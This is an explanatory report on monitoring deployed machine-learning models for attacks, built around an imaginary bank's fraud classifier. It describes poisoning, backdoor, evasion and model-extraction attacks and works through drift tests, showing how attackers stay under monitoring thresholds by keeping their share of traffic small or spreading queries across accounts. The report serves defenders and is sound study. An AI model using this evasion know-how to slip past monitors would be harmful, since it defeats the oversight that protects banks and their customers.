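# Detecting attacks on deployed machine-learning models through drift checks, accuracy tracking, error reports and query records

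## How deployed models are watched and how they are attacked

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. It is deployed once an organisation has trained it and begun to use its answers. Deployed models often go wrong for mundane reasons, such as a supplier changing a data format or customers taking up new habits. Organisations therefore compare incoming data with past data, track how often the answers are right, follow up complaints, and record who sent which inputs and when. People also attack deployed models, and some attacks change the quantities that these checks measure. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, inferred from interviews with practitioners that ordinary monitoring might reveal some attacks and miss others.

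### One payment, from request to outcome

Card fraud is a convenient example because researchers have described the path of a payment in detail. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, presents a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The example here is an imaginary bank that works mostly the same way. It has a fraud classifier, a model that sorts payments into genuine and fraudulent ones. Online shops reach the classifier through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which outside software sends requests and receives answers. A shop sends the details of a payment and gets back a fraud score between 0 and 1 and a decision to accept or decline. Shops can also request a score without charging the card. The partner's classifier scores payments just after authorisation, but the imaginary bank's scores them beforehand,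 so the payer learns the decision at once.

A payment request includes the card, shop, amount, date and time. Simple checks cover the card's status, the number of attempts, the balance and the spending limit, and hand-written rules then refuse the most obvious frauds. For payments that pass, the bank's software adds aggregated features, which summarise the card's past use, such as average weekly spending or the place of the last purchase. These features can show that an otherwise ordinary purchase, such as a €400 camera, is unusual for a card previously used only for groceries. The classifier turns the payment's details and the aggregated features into a score, and the bank declines the payment if the score exceeds a threshold. The score also measures the classifier's confidence, which is high at 0.98 or 0.02 and low at 0.5.

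The bank takes longer to find out whether the classifier's answer was right. Investigators call the cardholders behind the highest-scoring payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent, but they have time to check only a small part of the day's payments. The bank learns of other frauds when cardholders dispute charges on their statements. It counts any remaining payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. The correct answer for an input is called its true label, though in this system "genuine" often means only that nobody disputed the payment. At the end of each day, the bank retrains the classifier on the labels it has.

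| Step | What it leaves to monitor | When the bank has it |
|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | Sending account, card, time, refused attempts (the query record) | At once |
| Software assembles the input | Amounts, countries, shops, aggregated features | At once |
| The classifier answers | Scores, and the proportion of payments declined | At once |
| Investigators ring cardholders | True labels for a few high-scoring payments | Within about a day |
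| Customers react | Disputed charges; complaints about genuine payments that the bank declined | Days to weeks |
| The dispute period ends | Labels for all remaining payments, "genuine" by default | About a month |
| The bank retrains the classifier | New training data; differences between the old and new models' answers | Daily |

US banking regulators treat monitoring as part of sound practice but do not prescribe how a bank should do it. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. One of those agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the new text contains no enforceable standards, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

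### Failing without an error message

*Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs, meaning how common the various values are. At Christmas, for example, a bank receives more payments for gifts and larger sums than in June, and its model may produce more high scores.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 small payments to food-delivery services every day, and that in spring ten of them are frauds. By autumn, fraudsters have started testing stolen cards this way, and 300 are frauds. The inputs have not drifted, because the amounts, hours and places look the same as before, but a low score for such a payment is now much more likely to be wrong. The Christmas rush, by contrast, may change the inputs a great deal without making the classifier less accurate. Dal Pozzolo and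 colleagues use the term more broadly, counting changes in customers' habits as concept drift too.

A deployed model can give wrong answers without the software crashing or reporting an error. A classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for any well-formed input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Only the true label can show whether a score of 0.03 is wrong. A confident score is little reassurance, because the same calculation produces both the answer and the confidence.

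When a bank uses a model to detect card fraud, the frauds the model misses take the longest to be labelled. Investigators call cardholders about payments with high scores, so a fraud that scores 0.03 goes undetected until the cardholder notices it. If the cardholder never does, the bank records the payment as genuine. Accuracy can also hide the model's failures because fraud is rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a classifier that accepts every payment is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud.

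### Attacks on the training data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by the access an attacker needs, such as control of some of the training data, control of the inputs to a finished model, or only the ability to send queries. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker alters the training data to change the model's later behaviour.

Anyone with a card contributes a little to the bank's training file, because the bank fills it with customers' payments and takes most of its labels from what customers report or fail to report. Outsiders cannot normally edit the file, however, and *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, points out that the bank assigns the labels itself.

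In *availability poisoning*, an attacker tries to make the model worse on many or all inputs. A gang that held several thousand cards could dispute its own ordinary purchases, so that supermarket and petrol payments entered the training data labelled as fraud. If the bank believed enough of the disputes, the retrained classifier would start to decline honest customers' payments. The gang would need many accounts and a plausible story for each dispute.

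*Targeted poisoning* changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Paladini and colleagues designed such an attack against systems that screen bank transfers. The attacker trains a stand-in for the bank's model, generates frauds that resemble a victim's own habits, discards those the stand-in flags, and submits the others. The bank adds any fraud it mistakes for a legitimate transfer to its training data. The next version of the model is then slightly more permissive, so the attacker can raise the sum. The attack requires access to the victims' accounts, some knowledge of how they spend, and time.

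A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, a gang's accomplices could use their own cards for suspicious-looking purchases late at night, always for €437.50 at the same small web shop. When an investigator rings, they truthfully confirm the purchase. In time the classifier may come to score that combination of shop and amount as safe, and the gang can then charge €437.50 to stolen cards at that shop. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker must control some of the training data, to plant the pattern, and later inputs, to present it.

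In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) think it extremely hard for fraudsters, even many working in parallel, to inject enough transactions to affect a model that learns from a large payment system's traffic. But they also note that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight, which would help an attacker. The attack is also easier for a gang that needs to shift the model's answers only for a small group of payments.

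### Attacks on the finished model

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the training data. The altered input, which often differs only slightly from the original, is called an *adversarial example*. For example, a thief with a stolen card number wants €900 worth of goods. A fraud classifier declines a €900 phone from a foreign shop at three in the morning, so the thief tries three €300 gift cards from a domestic shop at lunchtime, and the payments go through.

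A card thief can alter only some features of a payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) separates the features the thief sets (the amount) from those the thief knows but can't set (the card number) and those hidden from the thief (the card's past payments). Researchers who attack image classifiers usually look for changes too small for a person to see. A card thief's changes don't have to be that small, because investigators look at only the most suspicious payments, so the thief can change the amount as much as the theft allows.

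An attacker can evade a model by altering their own request, without altering the company's data or getting into its internal systems. The thief with the gift cards, for example, never touched the bank's servers. NIST uses the term *black-box* for attacks in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's insides and works through the interfaces open to normal users. Some practitioners believe that evasion requires internal access. One engineer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worked for a firm that offered its models over an exposed API, but thought adversarial examples were possible only for someone who had got deep into the firm's backend, the servers and databases behind that API.

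Such an attacker can send an input, look at the answer, adjust the input and try again, even if the only answer is "accept" or "decline". The attacker can also train a separate model on similar data, find inputs that fool it, and send those to the bank, since inputs that fool one model often fool another built for the same task. Neither method requires a break-in, although an attacker who could read the model's parameters could calculate which alteration would work.

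Trial and error is harder against payment-fraud models than against image classifiers, because every attempt is a real transaction and the bank blocks cards along the way. An accepted payment may not mean the attack has worked, since an investigator can still block the card afterwards. Attackers can avoid these problems by training a separate model, but labelled records of card fraud are hard to get.

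The remaining type of attack is the *exploratory attack*, in which an attacker queries a model to learn about the model or its training data. A fraudster who registered with the bank as an online shop could request scores for 50,000 invented payments, varying the amount, the hour and the country, and then train a classifier on the answers. That classifier would approximate the bank's, so the fraudster could test frauds on it without risking a card. This is called *model extraction*, or distillation when the model is a language model. Other exploratory attacks seek information about the training data, such as whether it included a particular customer's payments.

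The fraudster needs only an account with permission to send queries, but usually has to send many of them. A fraudster without a shop account can use stolen cards instead. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force version in which fraudsters make many payments on many cards to learn what the model accepts, and lose some of the cards in the process.

### What decides whether an attack leaves a trace

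An attack appears in the bank's records as payments, scores and labels, in the same format as everyone else's. Three properties determine whether it stands out.

One is its *attack share*, the fraction of the model's traffic, or of its training data, that comes from the attacker. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 200 are frauds by one gang. The gang's share is 0.02%. If its frauds average €500 and all other payments average €50, the gang raises the day's average payment by nine cents. The share can be much larger in a *slice*, a subset of traffic that an organisation monitors separately, such as one customer, region or product. If all 200 frauds go to a single shop that handles a thousand payments a day, the gang's share of the shop's payments is 20%, and the shop's average payment rises from €50 to €140. An attack that is negligible in the traffic as a whole can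 therefore be obvious in a slice.

Attacks also differ in how much they change inputs and answers. A thief who cuts a payment from €900 to €300 alters it a lot but makes it less conspicuous, because the bank's staff never see the planned €900 and can compare the payment that arrives only with ordinary traffic. Successful availability poisoning turns many right answers into wrong ones, whereas a well-made backdoor changes almost none until an input contains the trigger pattern.

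Finally, attacks differ in how often the attacker must contact the system. A fraud rehearsed on a copied model might succeed on the first attempt, but building the copy took 50,000 queries. Each query may have looked harmless, but every one left an account name and a time in the query record. Gradual targeted poisoning needs fewer contacts and spreads them over several rounds of retraining.

Different checks detect different properties of an attack. A statistical comparison of this week's payments with last month's responds to both the share of payments affected and how much they change, so a few very strange payments or many slightly strange ones may set it off. A query record is most useful for detecting repetition. Attackers can trade one property for another by spreading their queries over more accounts or by slowing down, but accounts cost money, and the bank may retrain the model before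 a slow attack is finished. The bank is therefore most likely to notice attacks that can't work without a large share of the traffic, large changes, or frequent repetition.

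## What organisations monitor, and whether they look for attacks

An attack that leaves a trace in a company's records goes unnoticed unless somebody checks those records. Researchers have been asking practitioners about this since at least 2020. Many organisations monitor their models for ordinary faults, but there is little evidence that many monitor them for attacks.

### Twenty-one interviews and an inference

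Mink and colleagues recruited data scientists and data engineers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid them $89 for a 90-minute interview. The job advertisement did not mention security, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it. The 21 participants had one to 14 years' experience and built models for purposes such as valuing property, recognising speech and forecasting sales. Nearly half did not know that attacks on machine-learning models existed, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

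None of the organisations monitored a model for attacks. Several tracked accuracy or general software metrics, and several others ignored their models after deployment.

One engineer's team checked "from time to time" for unnoticed changes in its data by statistically comparing "the data now versus one month ago". This check might pick up some attacks, but the engineer, who thought that evasion required access to the firm's backend, did not connect it with attackers. Another participant, a research scientist with 13 years' experience who worked on speech recognition, relied on clients to report errors, which the team then looked into.

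Mink and colleagues used these accounts to infer which kinds of attack such monitoring might catch. Poisoning can change a model's performance a great deal, so accuracy figures or complaints may reveal it. Exploratory attacks may also show up, because they require repeated interaction with the model. Evasion can be subtle and may need few interactions, so it may go undiscovered. They added that such monitoring would detect an attack only after it had harmed the system and its users.

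The authors did not test this inference. They attacked no models and report no case in which a participant's monitoring caught an attack. The inference also has two weak points. First, "poisoning" includes backdoors and other targeted attacks, which can leave a model's overall performance almost unchanged. Second, neither of the two checks participants described counts the queries each account sends, so it isn't clear which of them would reveal repeated probing. A monthly comparison of inputs might, if the probing made up a large enough share of the traffic.

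Complaints are the clearest case of detecting an attack only after it has done damage, because clients can complain only about errors that have already happened. Periodic comparisons can also detect an attack late. If a bank compares its data on the first of each month, a gang that starts on the second has about four weeks before the next comparison. But some attacks do most of their harm at the end, so detecting them partway through can still limit the damage. A fraudster who needs 50,000 answers to copy a classifier will have a much worse copy if the bank closes the account after 10,000. Similarly, a bank that notices strange labels before it retrains its classifier can leave them out.

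The interviews also do not show how common attack monitoring is. The authors wanted a varied sample rather than a representative one, and they warn against generalising from people who take freelance work on Upwork. Even a random sample of 21 would be too small to establish that hardly anyone looks for attacks, because if one practitioner in ten did, about 11% of such samples would include none of them.

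The interviews are more informative about why a signal might go unrecognised. A data scientist and manager who worked in banking expected the company's security team to be the first line of defence against attacks on models, but described that team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Only one participant, who worked in defence, had colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security. In a company organised like the bank, the only people who see a shift in a model's inputs are people who don't usually think about attackers.

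### How many practitioners monitor their models

More recently, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They recruited 63 through social media, mainly by sending messages on LinkedIn, and the other 28 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research.

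Of the 91 respondents, 77% said they monitored their systems in production. Automated monitoring was the most common method, used by 47% of all respondents. Another 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback, as the speech researcher did, and 2% combined these methods.

These figures may make monitoring look more common than it is. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the same paper, found that most models in production were not monitored at all. Both results can be true, because a practitioner who monitors one model and neglects four others would still answer yes in the 2025 survey. Its sample is also unusual, with 35% of respondents living in Pakistan and 23% in Australia.

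Unlike the people Mink and colleagues interviewed, some of these respondents did look for attacks. They monitored for threats including adversarial attacks, data leakage and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into the text a language model reads. They mostly used general security tools, such as web application firewalls and systems that gather security logs in one place. When they found a problem, they might limit how many requests a user could send or replace API keys. The authors do not say how many respondents did any of this.

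Of the problems that respondents reported having met in production, 11% were security and privacy violations and 38% were poor model performance. The 11% covers accidental data leaks as well as poisoning and model theft, with no separate figures for each. Some attacks may also be counted in the 38%. If poisoning made a model less accurate and the team blamed drift, they would have reported a performance problem.

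The survey also gives some idea of how long the damage might last. About 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, 44% said one or two days, and 16% said less than a day. At 200 frauds a day, the gang in the earlier example would take €300,000 in three days. An attack could easily last longer, since these times describe problems that somebody eventually found.

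### What monitoring tools measure

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on what the available monitoring methods can do. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are grey literature, which is material published outside academic journals and conferences. Most of the grey literature is websites for monitoring tools.

The authors sorted what the sources monitor into 15 properties. The table shows how 13 of them rank.

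| How many sources monitor it | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Operational performance | Speed, software errors, cost and use of computing resources |
| Most | Feature drift | Changes in the distribution of inputs |
| Most | Safety | Harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour by the model |
| Most | Prediction drift | Changes in the distribution of outputs |
| Many | Data quality | Missing, inconsistent or invalid data |
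| Many | Predictive performance | Accuracy and similar measures, checked against outcomes |
| Fewer | Business impact | Effects on users and on the organisation's results |
| Fewer | Fairness | Differences in how the model treats groups of people |
| Fewer | Feature-attribution drift | Changes in which inputs influence the answers most |
| Few | Retrieval quality | Whether a language model looks up relevant documents |
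| Few | Compliance | Whether the organisation can audit the system and show that it follows policy |
| Few | Reasoning | Whether a model's written reasoning is readable, correct and in line with its goal |
| Two | Concept drift | Changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers |

Concept drift has the least coverage, with two of the 94 sources. Fraudsters can cause it without changing the inputs much, as with the stolen cards tested on food deliveries, so comparing this month's payments with last month's may miss it. However, the count probably understates how many organisations would notice. Many more sources cover predictive performance, and a bank that tracks its classifier's accuracy will see some of the effects of concept drift even if it never uses the term. But monitoring either concept drift or predictive performance means waiting for true labels.

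Safety ranks near the top, but this is weak evidence that many organisations look for attacks, because the category is broad and mainly concerns generative AI. It includes tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which screen a language model's conversations for harmful content, whether or not anyone is attacking the model. It also includes some tools that look for attackers, such as Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop people from tricking a language model into giving dangerous answers. None of these filters would help a bank find false labels in its records of card payments.

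No other category mentions attacks. The paper also lists 11 kinds of information that monitoring methods use, and the one most like a query record is "user and business activity". Most methods that use this information raise an alarm when a number crosses a fixed threshold. That could catch one account sending 50,000 requests in a day, but catching the same requests spread over a hundred accounts would require a low daily limit per account.

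The review's search method may explain part of the gap. The search terms included "drift detection" and "anomaly detection" but no words for attacks or security. The review also excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, which would exclude much academic work on detecting adversarial examples. It is therefore better evidence of what people call monitoring than of what methods exist for detecting attacks.

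There is also little evidence that the monitoring methods work. Of the 94 sources, 78 present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, and 42 of the 45 were grey literature. Another 24 reported offline or controlled tests, mostly on stored data. Only nine reported an evaluation in live production. Some vendors cite usage figures instead. Coralogix says more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Neither figure measures how many problems the tools found or missed.

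This limits what we can conclude about the inference from the interviews. A drift monitor that has never been formally tested on ordinary faults may also miss poisoning that greatly changes a model's performance. Even a good result on ordinary faults would not show how well the monitor detects an attacker who knows about it and tries to stay below its threshold.

### Which attacks practitioners fear, and which they have met

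Earlier researchers asked directly about attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), who worked at Microsoft, interviewed people at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one, they spoke to the person in charge of building models and the person in charge of security, who were sometimes the same. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 25 out of 28.) One security analyst, whose main worries were malware and targeted phishing emails, thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

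Respondents also named the attack that would affect their organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning, six were model stealing and only two were adversarial examples. If Mink and colleagues are right, ordinary monitoring has some chance of revealing poisoning, which worried the organisations most, but may well miss adversarial examples, which were among the attacks that worried them least. But respondents could name only one attack, so those who chose poisoning may also have worried about adversarial examples.

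Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that security analysts could not see how machine-learning systems were operating. They recommended that developers work out which attacks would do the most harm, log the events that would reveal them, and send those logs to the software that security teams already use. The respondents in 2025 who gathered security logs in one place did something similar.

Fear of an attack is different from experience of one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24, or 17.3%, said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. The authors then read the descriptions of what had happened:

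- Five described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
- Six described data breaches, which probably had nothing to do with machine learning.
- Four described other security problems, such as intruders using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine were blank or too vague to classify.

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent spam to find out how best to get through a recruitment system. One of the poisoning cases was vague. In the other, workers at a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

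Respondents mentioned two more cases elsewhere in the survey. One had seen a new version of a malware detector perform worse than the last because a single family of malware was over-represented in its training data. A badly configured filter had caused this, though it looked like poisoning. Another had watched users repeatedly probe the company's spam and abuse filters by posting variations of a comment to see what would trigger them, and then share what they had learned.

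The low number of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that attacks were rare. Respondents could report only what their organisations had noticed, and successful evasion may leave no trace. The quoted replies also don't explain how anyone discovered the attacks, so they don't show whether monitoring helped.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is newer but adds little on this point, because it did not study monitoring. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had met security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so these five had not necessarily seen an attack.

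They found that professionals who had studied security were more concerned about attacks on models (p = 0.017), but found no clear link between concern and having studied machine learning (p = 0.101). Twelve people are too few to establish much, but the result fits what Mink and colleagues heard from data scientists who thought of security as a separate field. On the academic side, 15 students tried two exercises, one of which was to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security.

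### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes attack detection a legal duty for some systems. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Confidentiality attacks would include at least some exploratory attacks. The article does not prescribe a method, so a provider could argue that drift checks and accuracy tracking are enough. That argument would be hard to make for subtle evasion if the inference from the interviews is correct.

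No high-risk system has to meet this requirement yet. The duties for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, consistent with the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), which gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU time.

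Even then, the duty would probably not apply to the imaginary bank's fraud classifier, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

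## Comparing current inputs and outputs with past data

A drift check compares current data with past data, as one engineer's team did when it compared "the data now versus one month ago". The check doesn't require true labels, so an organisation can run it as soon as inputs arrive, often weeks before it learns which of the model's answers were wrong. But the check compares whole batches of inputs, so it can miss an attacker's inputs, which are usually a small part of any batch.

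### The steps of a drift check

To check whether today's payments resemble last month's, the imaginary bank first chooses a reference window of past data that it treats as normal and a current window of recent data to compare with it. The current window usually has a fixed length, such as a day. The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward so that it always covers, say, the previous month. Slow changes eventually become noticeable against a fixed reference window, but that window goes out of date. If the window slides, an attack that lasts long enough becomes part of the data the bank treats as normal.

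The length of the windows also affects which changes the comparison detects. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) looked for a leak in a water network by comparing pressure readings over time. Comparing one-day windows flagged weekends, when people use water differently, while comparing one-week windows mainly flagged the leak.

Next, the bank reduces each payment to a few numbers. It might keep the amount, the hour and the country, or only the classifier's fraud score. Images need more reduction, because even a small photograph contains thousands of pixel values. The check will miss any change that affects only the information the bank discarded in the reduction.

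The bank's software then calculates how much the two windows differ. It can use a distance, which grows as the windows become less alike, or a two-sample test, which also gives a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution.

The bank also needs a threshold. For a statistical test, this is a significance level, commonly 5%, and the software raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. For a distance, the threshold is often a conventional value. In their review of 94 sources on monitoring, Naveed and colleagues found that threshold checks and distances were among the most prominent ways of detecting problems. The sources covered statistical tests less, and checks on individual slices of traffic less still.

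Finally, the software raises an alarm, and either a person investigates or the software responds automatically. Batra's university lecture *Model Monitoring & Observability* gives the example of a rule that retrains the model whenever drift passes a threshold. If poisoned data had caused the drift, this rule would train the next model on that data.

### Four measures of difference

Suppose a bank's normal customers make 10% of their payments at night, between midnight and 6 a.m., and an attacker makes all of their payments then. If the attacker sends 10% of the payments in the current window, night payments account for 19% of that window: 9% from normal customers (10% of the remaining 90%) and 10% from the attacker.

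The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, or KS test, compares one numerical column at a time. Let F(z) be the proportion of reference inputs with a value of z or less, and G(z) the same proportion in the current window. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(z) − G(z)|, over all values of z

The gap for the hour of payment is largest at six in the morning. By then, 10% of the reference payments and 19% of the current ones have taken place, so D is 0.09. With a very large reference window and n current inputs, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36/√n. For 1,000 current payments the threshold is 0.043, so the bank would get an alarm.

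The *chi-squared test* compares categories, such as countries or types of shop. For each category, O is the number of current inputs observed and E is the number expected if nothing has changed:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Of 1,000 current payments, the bank expects 100 at night and 900 by day but finds 190 and 810. X² is therefore 90²/100 + 90²/900 = 90, while anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for two categories. (This again assumes a very large reference window. With a smaller one, the expected counts come from both windows pooled.)

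The *population stability index* (PSI) is a distance that banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. The software divides a column into groups, often ten, and compares the proportion of inputs in each group in the reference window (r) and the current window (c):

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Batra teaches 0.2 as the upper level. In the example, the PSI is 0.09 × ln(0.19/0.10) + (−0.09) × ln(0.81/0.90), or about 0.067, so the bank would get no alarm.

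*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many columns at once. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they grow further apart, with σ setting how quickly. If x and x′ are different inputs from the reference window, and y and y′ are different inputs from the current one, then

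MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If nothing has changed, two payments from different windows are on average as similar as two from the same window, and MMD² is close to zero. To get a p-value, the software pools all the payments, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates MMD². It does this hundreds of times. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original.

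Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can respond to unusual combinations of ordinary values, which column-by-column tests miss, but comparing every pair of inputs is slow. A window of 100,000 payments contains about five billion pairs.

### Classifiers and the model's own outputs

Another way to compare two windows is to train a second classifier to tell them apart, as described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). The software labels every reference input 0 and every current input 1, shuffles equal numbers of both together, trains the classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier has no difference to learn, so its accuracy should be about 50%.

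According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), chance accuracy on n held-out inputs is roughly normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% would therefore be significant at the 5% level. The method suits large datasets better than small ones because the inputs used for training can't also be used for testing.

This classifier can also help the bank's staff investigate an alarm. It scores each current payment by how unlike past payments it looks, so staff can start with the payments that look most different. If an attack caused the alarm, some of the attacker's payments may be among them.

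The bank can also test its fraud classifier's outputs, comparing this week's scores with last month's using a KS test, or the numbers of accepted and declined payments using a chi-squared test. This leaves one column to test instead of dozens, and that column reflects the features that matter most to the classifier's answers. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is better than comparing the average because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, two changes in a bank's customers can push the average in opposite directions and leave it almost unchanged.

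### How a small attack share weakens the signal

Let P be the distribution of normal inputs, Q the distribution of the attacker's inputs, and e the attack share. If normal customers have not changed their behaviour, the current window has the distribution

M = (1 − e)P + eQ

Now take any property that an input may have, such as being a night payment, and call it A. Its frequency in the current window differs from its normal frequency by

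M(A) − P(A) = e × [Q(A) − P(A)]

The difference in square brackets is between −1 and 1, so the frequency of A can change by at most e. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the frequency of any property, so the distance between current and normal traffic is at most e. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic can't change the frequency of any property by more than one percentage point, however strange the inputs are.

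If attacks make up a share e of current inputs and the rest resemble past data, the frequency of any property can change by at most e. This limits every measure described so far. The KS statistic is the largest difference in how often values fall at or below some threshold z, so apart from sampling noise it can't exceed e. The best possible classifier for telling old inputs from new is right at most 50% + e/2 of the time, or 50.5% when e is 1%. MMD² shrinks with the square of e, and so does PSI when e is small and normal traffic also has the property being measured.

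Collecting more inputs makes a small difference easier to detect because it reduces the noise. If a proportion p of normal inputs have a property, the proportion in a random sample of n inputs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This noise falls as 1/√n, while the signal is proportional to the attack's share e, so the sample needed grows as 1/e². To detect an attack with a tenth of the share, the bank needs 100 times as many inputs.

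To get actual numbers, the bank must also choose the test's power, the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a real change. With a very large reference window, a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of inputs needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (change in proportion)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. In the example, p is 0.1 and the change is 0.9e, so n is about 0.87/e².

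| Attack share | Night payments in the current window | KS statistic | PSI | Best classifier's accuracy | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.09 | 0.067 | 54.5% | 87 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 50.45% | 8,700 |
| 0.1% | 10.09% | 0.0009 | 0.000009 | 50.045% | 870,000 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula ignores the slightly larger noise during an attack, and including it raises 87 to about 104. If the reference window is only as large as the current one, the numbers roughly double. The bank also must test the right property. If it tests 100 properties at once and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, 87 becomes about 208.

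For a large bank, normal daily variation may be a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs. The imaginary bank handles a million payments a day, so it would have 870,000 within a day. But if attacks made up 0.1% of payments, the share of payments made at night would rise only from 10% to 10.09%. If that share normally varies by more than 0.09 percentage points from one day to the next, extra data won't help.

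Checking slices of the data separately can greatly reduce the sample needed to detect an attack. In the earlier example, a gang's frauds made up 0.02% of all payments but 20% of those at a single shop. If the frauds all took place at night, the bank would need about 22 million payments, or 22 days of traffic, to detect the change overall, but only about 22 payments at the shop. The sample needed is a million times smaller because the attack share at the shop is 1,000 times larger.

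The 1/e² rule applies when normal inputs sometimes have the property too. If they never do, a single occurrence justifies an alarm, and the bank only needs enough inputs to be likely to include one of the attacker's. An 80% chance of including one takes about 16 inputs when the attacker's share is 10%, 160 at 1% and 1,600 at 0.1%, so the number grows only as 1/e.

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cite a more general result that covers both cases. The sample size needed to tell two distributions apart is roughly 1 divided by their squared Hellinger distance. The squared distance is the sum of (√p − √m)² over all possible values, where p and m are a value's frequencies in the two distributions. It is proportional to e² when normal inputs share the attacker's property,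 and approximately e when they never have it.

An attacker whose inputs contain something new, such as a shop code the bank has never recorded, is therefore much easier to detect than one who sends too many inputs of a familiar kind. But the bank needs a check that can handle new values, because, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, the PSI becomes infinite when a group is empty in one of the windows.

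### When a fixed threshold misses what a test detects

At a 10% attack share, a test could detect the extra night payments from about 87 inputs, but the PSI is only 0.067. More data will not raise it above 0.1, because the PSI estimates the size of a change, not how certain the bank can be that one occurred. In this example, the PSI reaches 0.1 at an attack share of about 12.5% and 0.25 at about 21%.

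Du Pisanie and colleagues criticise the usual levels for ignoring the number of inputs and the number of groups. In the method they describe instead, the bank draws many random samples from the reference distribution, each as large as the current window, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these PSIs exceed. With two groups and 10,000 payments, this threshold would be about 0.0004, far below a PSI of 0.067.

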